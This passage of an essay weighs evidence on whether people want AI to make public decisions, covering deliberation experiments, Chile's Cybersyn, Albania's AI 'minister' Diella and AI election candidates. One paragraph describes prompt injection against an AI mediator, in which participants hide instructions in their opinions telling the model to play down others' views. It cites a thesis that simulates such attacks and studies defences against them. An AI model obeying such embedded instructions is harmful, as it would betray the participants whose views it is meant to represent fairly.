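| The process is fair, satisfactory and appropriate | −0.35 | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| The decision will achieve its goals | −0.22 | −0.08 (could be chance) |
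| I accept the decision and agree with it | −0.35 | +0.03 (could be chance) |

AI alone scored lowest on everything, though its gap with the mixed arrangement on achieving goals could also be chance.

The result on goals is odd because the budget was identical. Starke and Lünich had expected participants to rate AI above politicians here, given its reputation for accuracy. Instead, participants thought the same spending would do less for things like transport and the environment if an AI had chosen it. Perhaps they couldn't judge a budget of 160 billion euros from a chart, so they relied on their opinion of the decision-maker. If so, an AI with a good record could win them over. A good record would help less with the complaint that citizens have no influence, since it wouldn't give them any.

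Participants also rated the mixed arrangement 4.2 out of 5 for how automated it was, close to the 4.5 for AI alone, yet they accepted its budget as readily as the politicians' own. So they don't seem to have minded automation much as long as someone elected had to approve the result. But the text they read didn't specify how closely the politicians would check the AI's proposal. In practice, the politicians could end up just signing what the AI decides, which is what Danaher feared.

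These differences are all small, and participants preferred politicians to AI even though they gave the politicians only 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' influence. The volunteers were better educated than Germans in general, which may have made them more favorable to the EU as it is. In 2019 hardly anyone had talked to an AI that could defend a budget in plain language, so the sizes of the differences are out of date. The ranking has probably lasted, since in the 2026 Global Dialogues AI that helps people decide was still far more popular than AI that decides for them.

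### A rule for sharing money

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let an AI system design a rule for sharing money and had people vote on it after experiencing the results. Players saw the rival rules labelled "referee A" and "referee B", so they were voting on how each rule had treated them, not on whether they wanted an AI in charge.

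Four people played each game for real money. In every round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided it among the players.

If the rule splits the fund equally, each coin a player puts in returns only 0.4 of a coin to that player. Everyone does well if everyone contributes, but each player does better by holding back. Contributions under this rule fell from round to round. Other rules change who has a reason to hold back. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the three poorer players have 2 coins each and put in both. The fund then contains 11 coins and grows to 17.6. The table shows how three standard rules would divide it and how the AI's rule did in votes against each of them across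 all the games.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI's rule instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

When players are paid in proportion to the coins they contribute, everyone has a reason to contribute, but the poor end up with much less than the rich. Paying in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players contribute is better for the poor, but the rich player loses by contributing and tends to give less, which leaves less for everyone.

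To find a better sharing rule, Koster and colleagues first collected about 4,000 records of people playing the game. They trained neural networks to imitate how these people contributed and voted. Another AI system tried out sharing rules on the imitation players and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, used the new data to improve the imitation players, and repeated the process.

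The resulting rule mostly pays players according to the fraction of their coins they put in, but it gives almost nothing to a player who puts in less than about half. It beat all three standard rules overall, with its narrowest win over the rule that pays by fraction. When the rich player had 10 coins and the others only 2, it got 47.4 percent of the votes against that rule, which is too close to half to show which one players preferred.

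Koster and colleagues also compared the AI with human referees. They trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Another 244 people each played one game under the AI's rule and one under a human referee, and 63.3 percent voted for the AI. The human referees gave too little to poorer players who contributed generously. But they had practised far less than the AI, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat an experienced economist.

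A second AI system did worse because the researchers trained it on imaginary players who cared only about maximising their own winnings. When the players started with unequal amounts, it paid mainly the three poorer ones. The rich player stopped contributing, all four ended up with less, and 57.2 percent of participants preferred the first AI's rule, even though the second AI's rule favoured three of the four voters. This partly answers the worry that a majority can always divide the money at a minority's expense. The minority could withhold something the majority needed, and the AI trained on real behaviour had learned to keep the rich player contributing, but a minority in a real town may have nothing to withhold.

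The researchers had already settled most of what a town would argue about. They decided that success meant winning votes, that nobody could leave the game, and that players would choose between two rules. Having only two options also rules out the circular majorities behind Arrow's theorem. Once people had defined the problem this exactly, a small AI system with no memory of earlier rounds could solve it to most players' satisfaction. This is encouraging for the use of AI to design policy, but it is a weak argument for a general problem-solver, because a narrow one was enough.

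Koster and colleagues say that their results don't support "AI government" and that elected officials should keep control of implementing policies. Their results fit well with those of Starke and Lünich, because people can like a rule that an AI designed and still want someone they elected to adopt it.

### A mediator for divided groups

Most public disputes don't come with coins and a growth rate, so people have to argue about them in words. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator for this at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. It worked with small groups of people in Britain, usually five, as follows:

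1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on the opinion that person wrote. The system counts these predictions as votes and selects the best drafts.
4. The group members rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
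5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts and selects among them in the same way. The group ranks these too, and then chooses between the old winner and the new one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The system puts its drafts to a vote among simulated voters before it consults the real ones, so Arrow's theorem applies here too. The designers chose a counting method that keeps nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that another method could deliberately give minorities more weight. The choice of counting method is therefore a political one, and someone has to make it before the mediator starts writing.

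The researchers compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. Mediators earned a generous bonus for each of their statements that the others liked best. The others preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

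The machine won 56 percent of the time against amateur mediators, who each wrote only one statement and never got to revise it after criticism. Revision helped the machine a great deal. In other groups, about two thirds of participants preferred its revised statement to its first. A professional mediator with time for a second draft might well have beaten the 2024 version of the machine. That version ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and a current model would presumably write better statements.

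The effect on disagreement is more relevant to whether AI could solve a town's problems. In one set of groups, all the members were on the same side of the question 22.8 percent of the time before they used the machine and 38.6 percent of the time afterwards. People who only read and rated one another's opinions didn't move closer together. But when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, its members converged in much the same way. The convergence may therefore come mostly from having a good shared statement, whether a person or a machine writes it.

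The machine's main advantage would then be speed, since it writes in seconds what takes a person several minutes. The 2026 paper cites the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which took 20 years of consultation to reform. Faster drafting can't have saved much of that time. A mediator that could take in the views of thousands of patients at once might save more, but the experiments included at most five people at a time.

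The team then repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to match the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement that Britain should try to have fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers checked whether the machine had simply pushed people towards one side, and found no evidence that it had. Some participants changed their minds on divisive subjects, but only about the general direction of policy. They didn't have to decide which prisoners to release or whose taxes would pay for housing the new arrivals.

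Some critics object to aiming for consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may work against people reasoning for themselves. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, criticise the whole approach of treating democracy's troubles as something technology can fix. Tessler and colleagues answer the general worry about consensus by saying that a statement can describe a lasting disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it is fair to everyone. That seems right, and an agreed account of their disagreement would help the renters and homeowners of a divided town. But even if everyone endorsed the statement, the council would still have to choose between new homes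 and the view.

The machine also doesn't check facts, so it would look for common ground that accommodates the estate tenants' mistaken fear of demolition instead of correcting it.

### Who joins, and who cheats

The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, so their preference can't come from mistaking the machine for a person. But they had already agreed to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI for deliberation, describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They didn't see what an AI mediator produces, so some might change their minds after trying one. If they stayed away, the mediator would find the common ground among people who like AI, and the council might mistake this for the common ground of the whole town.

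Other people might join to cheat. Because a language model reads the opinions, a participant can include instructions to the model, for example to play down what everyone else wrote. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks in the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using data from a British deliberation experiment. Their success depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. The thesis also examines defences, such as detecting the hidden instructions and training the model to resist them. People can mislead a human mediator too, but not usually with instructions of this kind.

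Even an honest and popular mediator needs people to read, write and come back for another round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this need for participation as the current limit on such systems, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Each representative would have to predict what its person wants, and there is some evidence that it could. Gudiño-Rosero used an experiment in which Brazilian volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest more accurately than a simple rule that each voter always backs the policies of the candidate on their political side. Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

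Guessing someone's views from their party is a low standard but a relevant one, because voters in an election have to accept or reject a candidate's whole programme. An AI representative could support one party's housing policy and another's tax policy, as its owner might want. It would still be acting on a prediction, though, and fewer than one in ten participants in the Global Dialogues wanted an AI to attend a meeting in their place. People who send a representative also don't hear from the other side, and hearing them may help people accept defeat.

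### Accepting a defeat

Democracy depends on most people accepting public decisions that go against them, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could strengthen losers' consent. They recruited 181 Americans online, who voted on whether to raise the minimum wage to $30 an hour, use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly favour domestic workers over foreign ones. However participants voted, the researchers told them that the decision had gone against them.

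Before seeing the result, about half of the participants explored a map of other people's views. An AI had interviewed each of these people for about 45 minutes about their lives, work and opinions. The map positioned them according to another AI model's prediction of how strongly they supported the proposal. Participants could click on a person and hear recordings of them speaking, perhaps a nurse describing a staff shortage. Separately, the researchers varied whether participants had done the AI interview themselves.

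Participants who saw the map trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above roughly three quarters of those who hadn't seen it. They also better understood how the decisions were made and thought better of the people who disagreed with them. They were more willing to abide by the decisions, though this effect was smaller and less certain. Their opinions on the policies didn't measurably change. This is close to losers' consent, in which people keep their views but still trust a process that went against them.

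The effect was much weaker among people the AI had interviewed, whose trust the map raised by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that they felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. A tannery worker about to lose a job has more at stake than someone who gave a 45-minute interview, and would presumably be even harder to reconcile to an unfavorable decision.

The experiment also didn't compare the AI with a process run by people. Participants who didn't see the map got little more than an announcement of the result, and some of them said in later interviews that the process seemed rigged or impersonal. So the trial shows that hearing from other people is better than hearing nothing, but a town meeting might have worked as well or better. AI did make it cheap to gather people's views. The researchers collected more than 90 long interviews in two days, while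 a citizens' assembly of one or two hundred people can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

To make everyone lose, the researchers chose which people appeared on each participant's map. A supporter of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that was mostly against it, and an opponent saw the reverse. The voices were real, and the map raised trust even though the researchers had arranged the majority. This was a sensible way to study defeat, but the result is troubling because it shows that a system can make people trust a decision more whether or not the decision deserves it. Starke and Lünich warn of the opposite mistake, in which people reject a system that works well and fairly. Ratings of legitimacy are therefore poor evidence that a decision-maker is legitimate, and a town that used such a map would need someone independent to count the votes.

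Several participants also wanted more than a count. One complained that majority support is "not a reason", because it doesn't show whether the policy would be good for business. An AI system could easily supply such reasons, and people would then need a way to check those too.

The experiment did not affect anyone's wages, and the researchers measured trust during the same session. The persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded with time, and trust in a lost vote could fade in the same way. A better test would let a city use AI in this way for part of its real budget, choose at random which districts get it, and check a year later whether the losers had paid what they owed, gone to court or voted the council out. The city could still switch that AI off, so people's consent to it would not extend to a superintelligence they couldn't overrule. No experiment can safely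 show how they would feel about living under one.

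## What governments, users and voters have done

A few governments have used computer systems to manage food deliveries, fire stations or public contracts, starting long before modern AI. Unlike participants in an experiment, who know they can leave, the people affected by these systems never volunteered.

### Chile's factories and the truckers' strike

In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over Chilean firms faster than it could find people to run them. Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. They set up Project Cybersyn, which is often called an early attempt to run an economy by computer. It lasted until the military coup of September 1973.

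In Chile's Project Cybersyn, factories used telex machines (typewriters connected by telephone lines) to send only a few figures to Santiago, such as their stocks of raw materials and the number of absent workers. A program used past values to estimate what each figure should be and to distinguish chance variation from the start of a trend. If a cement works usually received 100 tonnes of coal a day, the program would ignore a drop to 98, but it would send a warning if deliveries fell to 90, then 80, then 70. The warning went to the factory first, and higher officials heard about it only if the factory hadn't fixed the problem within an agreed time. The project also included a simulator of the economy and a futuristic control room, which was built only as a prototype.

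Beer's design for Cybersyn partly answers Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, because it left most decisions to the people who knew the factory. They often noticed problems before the computer reported them. In a 2014 New Yorker essay, the critic Evgeny Morozov describes a manager who noticed a coal shortage at his cement factory and went to the mine to sort it out. Cybersyn's warning reached him several days later.

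The project's best-known success came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the telex machines to ask people where fuel and food were, which roads were open and who could still drive. By the usual account, about 200 loyal trucks kept food coming into Santiago while some 40,000 truckers were on strike. Those figures are hard to verify, but the telex network almost certainly helped. The project's forecasting software played little part.

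The strike ended in November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The telex network had gained him time, but he needed a political deal to get the trucks moving again. The truckers saw the network, which the government was using to solve a problem, as a way to break their strike.

### Fire stations in New York

In the late 1960s, fires and false alarms in New York City were rising quickly and money was short. The city had set up the New York City-RAND Institute with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation best known for military analysis. The institute built models of where fire companies should go.

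Its analysts couldn't easily calculate how many lives or buildings a fire company saved, so they concentrated on how quickly one could arrive. They found that the average distance to a fire follows a simple rule:

average distance ≈ c × √(area / number of free companies)

On a grid of streets, c is roughly 0.6 if distances are in miles. Suppose a poor district of 4 square miles has many fires and 16 fire companies, while a quiet district of the same size has 4. The average distance is 0.3 miles in the poor district and 0.6 in the quiet one. Closing one company adds 0.01 miles to the average in the poor district and 0.09 in the quiet one. A planner who wants to save money with the least effect on distance will therefore close companies in the poor district.

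However, the rule counts only free companies. If 12 of the poor district's 16 companies are out fighting fires, it has 4 left, the same as the quiet district, and losing one adds the same 0.09 miles. The analysts knew that availability mattered, but the journalist Joe Flood argues in *The Fires* (2010) that the city's closure model assumed companies were always in their stations and that traffic made no difference. These assumptions were nearly true in quiet districts but badly wrong in the South Bronx. Flood also reports that officials spared stations in neighbourhoods with political influence.

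The city closed or moved several fire companies in 1972, and more closures followed in the fiscal crisis of the mid-1970s. Poor parts of the Bronx and Brooklyn bore much of the loss. Flood counts seven Bronx census tracts that lost more than 97 percent of their buildings to fire and abandonment during the decade. It is disputed how much of this the closures caused, because fires were already increasing, and landlords were abandoning buildings and sometimes burning them for the insurance.

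The models were only advisory, and elected officials made the cuts. But a Bronx family could hardly argue with a travel-time calculation, which made a choice about who should bear the cuts look technical. An AI system with live data on traffic and alarms would avoid the error about busy companies. Someone would still have to decide whether to minimise the average distance, the number of deaths or the danger to the worst-protected district.

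### Albania's virtual minister

On September 11, 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella. bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reported that Diella would oversee everything the state buys from private firms. Rama went further, according to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025), saying that the AI would make all decisions on public tenders, which would become "100 per cent corruption-free".

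Corruption is a plausible problem to give to a machine. Albania ranked 80th out of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index, and the mayor of its capital was in pretrial detention on suspicion of corruption over public contracts. Prime Minister Edi Rama has called Albanians "a nation of cousins", where everyone knows someone and it is hard to be impartial. People already know how to award a contract fairly. The main obstacle is dishonest officials, and a machine has no relatives or friends to favour.

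Rama had announced that Diella would make decisions, but his government soon described its role as advisory. In WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025), Enio Kaso, who directs AI at the agency that built Diella, said AI would help at four steps, including drafting the terms of a tender, proposing who may bid and estimating the maximum price. A person would accept or reject each suggestion and remain responsible for it. Rama has also said that the government isn't delegating final decisions to Diella, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

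Diella has mostly answered questions and issued documents. It began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where citizens can get a family certificate with a digital seal within seconds of asking. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* cites official figures of 972,000 interactions and 36,000 sealed documents up to September 2025. By November 2026 the government claimed over 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

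Alfapress, relaying a *New York Times* report of January 2026, credits online applications with ending an old system of bribes for documents and appointments. People who apply online don't have to meet an official who could take a bribe. Albania had already put about 95 percent of its government services online before the chatbot arrived, so most of the credit belongs to the portal, which the chatbot makes easier to use.

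In January 2026 Diella was "soon" going to summarise bids for tenders. In November 2026, fourteen months after promising that an AI would decide every tender, Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing and said the government was ready to begin building its electronic system. The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, adds that decision-making will remain human. Rama has kept making announcements, including a second procurement system called Gjoni and 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, which Ukranews' *In Albania, "virtual minister" Diella will "give birth" to 83 AI assistants* reported.

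Outsiders can't easily check the progress. In *Korruptionsbekämpfung per KI?*, von Rechenberg's report for the German broadcaster ZDF, the Albanian IT expert Tomi Kallashi complains that nobody has explained what data Diella uses or how its makers trained it. The government may be responding to such complaints. Rama promised at the November presentation that firms that lose a tender will be able to check every page of the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

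### The case against the agency

Three months after the announcement, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against the agency that had built Diella, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI). Tirana Times (2025) reported measures against eight people, including house arrest for the agency's director and deputy director. Prosecutors suspected the two of belonging to a criminal group that rigged public contracts. They were examining 12 tenders, mainly for maintaining the state's servers, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*.

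Noa.al's *Dosja e AKSHI-t* (2026) describes how the rigging allegedly worked. A witness said the agency's leaders chose the winners in advance and the committees judging the bids followed orders. Investigators say officials wrote unfair entry criteria, manipulated the maximum prices, and held contests in which some firms bid only to make the competition look real. A later Tirana Times report adds that competitors allegedly faced threats and violence to make them drop their complaints.

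Nobody in these reports has been convicted, and the reported allegations do not involve a tender that Diella decided. BalkanWeb reported that Rama has defended the agency and said prosecutors rushed to arrest its director. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) called it ironic that the agency behind an anti-corruption minister was under investigation for rigging tenders.

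It is also a practical problem. Kaso wanted AI to draft, among other things, the entry criteria and maximum prices that officials allegedly manipulated. A system that drafted them in the same way for every tender could make favouritism harder, because an official who changed its draft would leave a record. But the people who chose the past contracts it was trained on, or wrote its instructions, may have relatives to favour, and they could bias every tender at once. Denisa Kele, an IT lecturer whom von Rechenberg interviewed, warned that the AI minister could become a well-disguised tool for abuse.

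Rama's November speech contained some evidence for conventional reform. He said that uncontested contracts had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent in the past year, and that 23 percent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. His government achieved this with new laws and procedures, before any AI helped choose winners. But Rama was defending his record, and a sham contest with three bidders would count as contested in these figures. An AI system that compared bids across thousands of tenders might spot firms that take turns losing. Prosecutors, who acted in this case without such a system, would still have to act on its findings.

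### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul parts of two presidential decrees that made the prime minister responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. They argued that the president had in effect invented a new kind of ministry. The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, and published its reasons on November 9.

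The court's reasons were mostly procedural. It found that the decrees set no general rule it could review and didn't by themselves create new powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). It also found that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about which institution holds which power. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court therefore never settled whether the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

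The government won the case, but the court's reasoning leaves little of what the government had originally promised. The court described Diella as a platform that officials use to process procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) quotes the court as writing that using a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" a public power. Those powers belong to the officials and bodies to which the constitution and the law assign them.

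Radio Nacional (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions the court set for using AI in government. There must be a clear legal basis, people must supervise the system, and officials must be able to suspend it if someone may have tampered with its data. Whoever holds the legal power stays responsible for what the AI does. An Albanian minister who follows Diella's advice still exercises the power and answers for it, whereas a legislature can give a central bank powers of its own.

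Albania doesn't yet have much law of the kind the court asked for. In December 2025 the civil society groups KShH and SCiDEV (2025) found that the state's guidance on AI was not binding and included no mechanism for oversight. The court's conditions also can't ensure that a minister who signs what the system recommends has read it. But they preserve the power to reverse a decision, and they were set by a conventional institution that the system's sponsors couldn't overrule.

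### The Emirates' cabinet

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to help write and revise laws. The AI system would link the country's laws to court rulings and public services, track the effects of each law, and suggest changes. The government said this could make law-making up to 70 percent faster. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies.

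These announcements described plans, and the 70 percent was a forecast. They included no results, such as an outside assessment of whether laws drafted with the system needed fewer corrections or worked better than comparable laws drafted without it. Speed is also an odd measure of success, because much of the time a law takes is spent consulting the people it will affect. Using AI to cut ten weeks of drafting to three would do little harm, but people would lose a chance to object if the time saved came from consultation.

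Even under this plan, the AI advises and people decide. The plan is also weak evidence of what Emiratis want, because the country's rulers choose the government, and its national assembly, half of whose members are elected, is only advisory. A ruler may find an AI adviser attractive because it helps him govern well without sharing power. Amodei hoped that governments would adopt AI economic planning while respecting self-determination, but it may be easiest to adopt where people have little self-determination.

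### What people ask chatbots for

Hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use AI. By July 2025, ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming, is the largest study of what people do with AI. It analysed about 1.5 million conversations from OpenAI's consumer plans, using software to sort the messages so that no researcher read them.

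Nearly four fifths of the messages fell into three groups. About 29 percent were requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring, exercise plans or how-to advice. Another 24 percent were requests for information, and 24 percent were requests for help with writing, mostly with text the user had already written. Programming accounted for about 4 percent. The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later.

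The study also sorted messages by what the user wanted from the AI. About 49 percent asked for information or advice, 40 percent asked it to produce something such as an email or a plan, and 11 percent just expressed a thought or feeling. That fits the surveys, in which advice was the most popular role for AI. But a user who asks a chatbot about a rash and follows its advice has perhaps delegated more than one who asks for a birthday poem.

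People who use AI for work do hand over whole tasks. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, reported in September 2025 that the share of conversations in which the user gave an instruction and took the result had risen from 27 to 39 percent in about eight months. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, 77 percent of uses followed this kind of pattern. The index's January 2026 report found that people on the Claude website were again working with the AI more often than handing the task over, so the trend among individuals isn't steady.

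Ordinary people have few occasions to work on society's problems, so their use of AI as a private assistant doesn't show that they have no interest in solving them. Someone may care more about clean rivers than about her emails and still write thirty emails for every letter to the council. She can ask a chatbot to finish the emails, but she has no reason to ask it to clean the river, because it can't. The categories also hide some public benefit, because a researcher who uses ChatGPT to analyse tumour samples appears in the same statistics as someone checking a sales report.

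The usage studies are strong evidence that people want AI to help with their own lives, but they can't show whether people want a general problem-solver for society, because nobody offers one.

### Votes for AI candidates

Elections are a better test of whether people want AI to rule. A few candidates have promised to let an AI make their decisions in office. In each case, the law required the candidate on the ballot to be human.

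| Election | What the candidate offered | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, Japan, April 2018 | Michihito Matsuda would use AI to set policy without favouritism | 4,013 | about 9% |
| Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, Britain, July 2024 | Steve Endacott would vote as "AI Steve" and its users decided | 179 | 0.3% |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, primary, August 2024 | Victor Miller would carry out every decision of a chatbot called VIC | 327 | about 3% |

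None of the three came close to winning. VIC is the clearest case of an AI making the decisions, because Miller promised only to carry out what it decided. His 3 percent of the vote is close to the 3.7 percent of Global Dialogues participants who wanted AI to decide for their community, but this is probably a coincidence. Miller was an unknown candidate running on a stunt, and OpenAI cut off his access to its tools during the campaign for breaking its rules on political use.

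The oldest and least capable AI received the largest share of the vote. If voters had been judging the technology, support should have been higher in 2024, after people had used ChatGPT, than in 2018. The number of candidates probably mattered more. Matsuda had few rivals in a race that the sitting mayor won easily, so he was an obvious choice for protest voters, whereas voters in Brighton had many small parties to choose from.

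AI Steve, which did worst of all, was also closer to direct democracy than to rule by an AI. Residents could talk to the chatbot at any hour and propose policies, and a panel of local people would then vote on them.

Candidates who use AI to gather voters' views have done far better in Japan. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and used AI to collect and sort voters' suggestions for his programme. He lost but received about 155,000 votes. His party, Team Mirai, won a seat in Japan's upper house in July 2025 and 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026. Some people may have voted for Team Mirai for other reasons, such as its ordinary policies on tax and childcare. Still, its voters chose human politicians who would consult AI and whom they could vote out, which is roughly what most people in the surveys said they wanted.

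### What the spending is for

Spending is the strongest evidence that somebody wants more powerful AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together invest several hundred billion dollars a year, much of it in data centres and chips for AI, and governments are investing too. If the companies say they are building a general problem-solver, this spending might seem to show enormous demand for one.

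Companies investing in AI seem to have commercial reasons for doing so. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which a firm could buy in place of labour. Meta uses its computing power to improve its advertising, and the cloud companies rent theirs to customers. AGI could also help to cure diseases, but investors could profit even if it didn't.

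Some of the spending comes from fear of falling behind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence would be worse. Both statements are sensible while rivals are building. As with the two states that would both rather abstain, they don't show what the companies would do if everyone else stopped.

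Spending can also understate what people want. Suppose one AI system would save a company $25 million a year in wages, and another would give a poor city's residents health benefits worth $30 million. The company can pay up to $25 million for its system. If the city can raise only $2 million, developers will work for the company, even though the residents would gain more. So a lack of investment in clean water doesn't prove that people don't want it.

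Investors fund solutions to public problems when there is a paying market for them. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, raised $600 million in March 2025. This was a serious investment in curing diseases with AI, though small next to the spending on data centres, and it went to a company that specialises in drugs rather than one building a general problem-solver.

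States have broader reasons to spend on AI than companies do, including military advantage, which depends on being ahead of other states. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for national security uses. The White House titled its July AI strategy *Winning the Race*.

Other public programmes are closer to the developers' promise. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, the Genesis Mission, with goals in energy, medicine and security. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is broader, covering science, industry, public services and governance. These plans show that some governments want AI's help with many problems at once. Both also refer to national strength and leave the decisions with officials.

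When governments want a problem solved, they can offer to pay for the solution. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major killer of young children in poor countries. Manufacturers would get the money only if they delivered effective vaccines that those countries had requested. A government could make a similar offer for clean water or an Alzheimer's treatment, open to anyone, including AI developers. Large public AI programmes instead mostly pay for chips, data centres and access to models, and these payments don't depend on whether a problem is solved.
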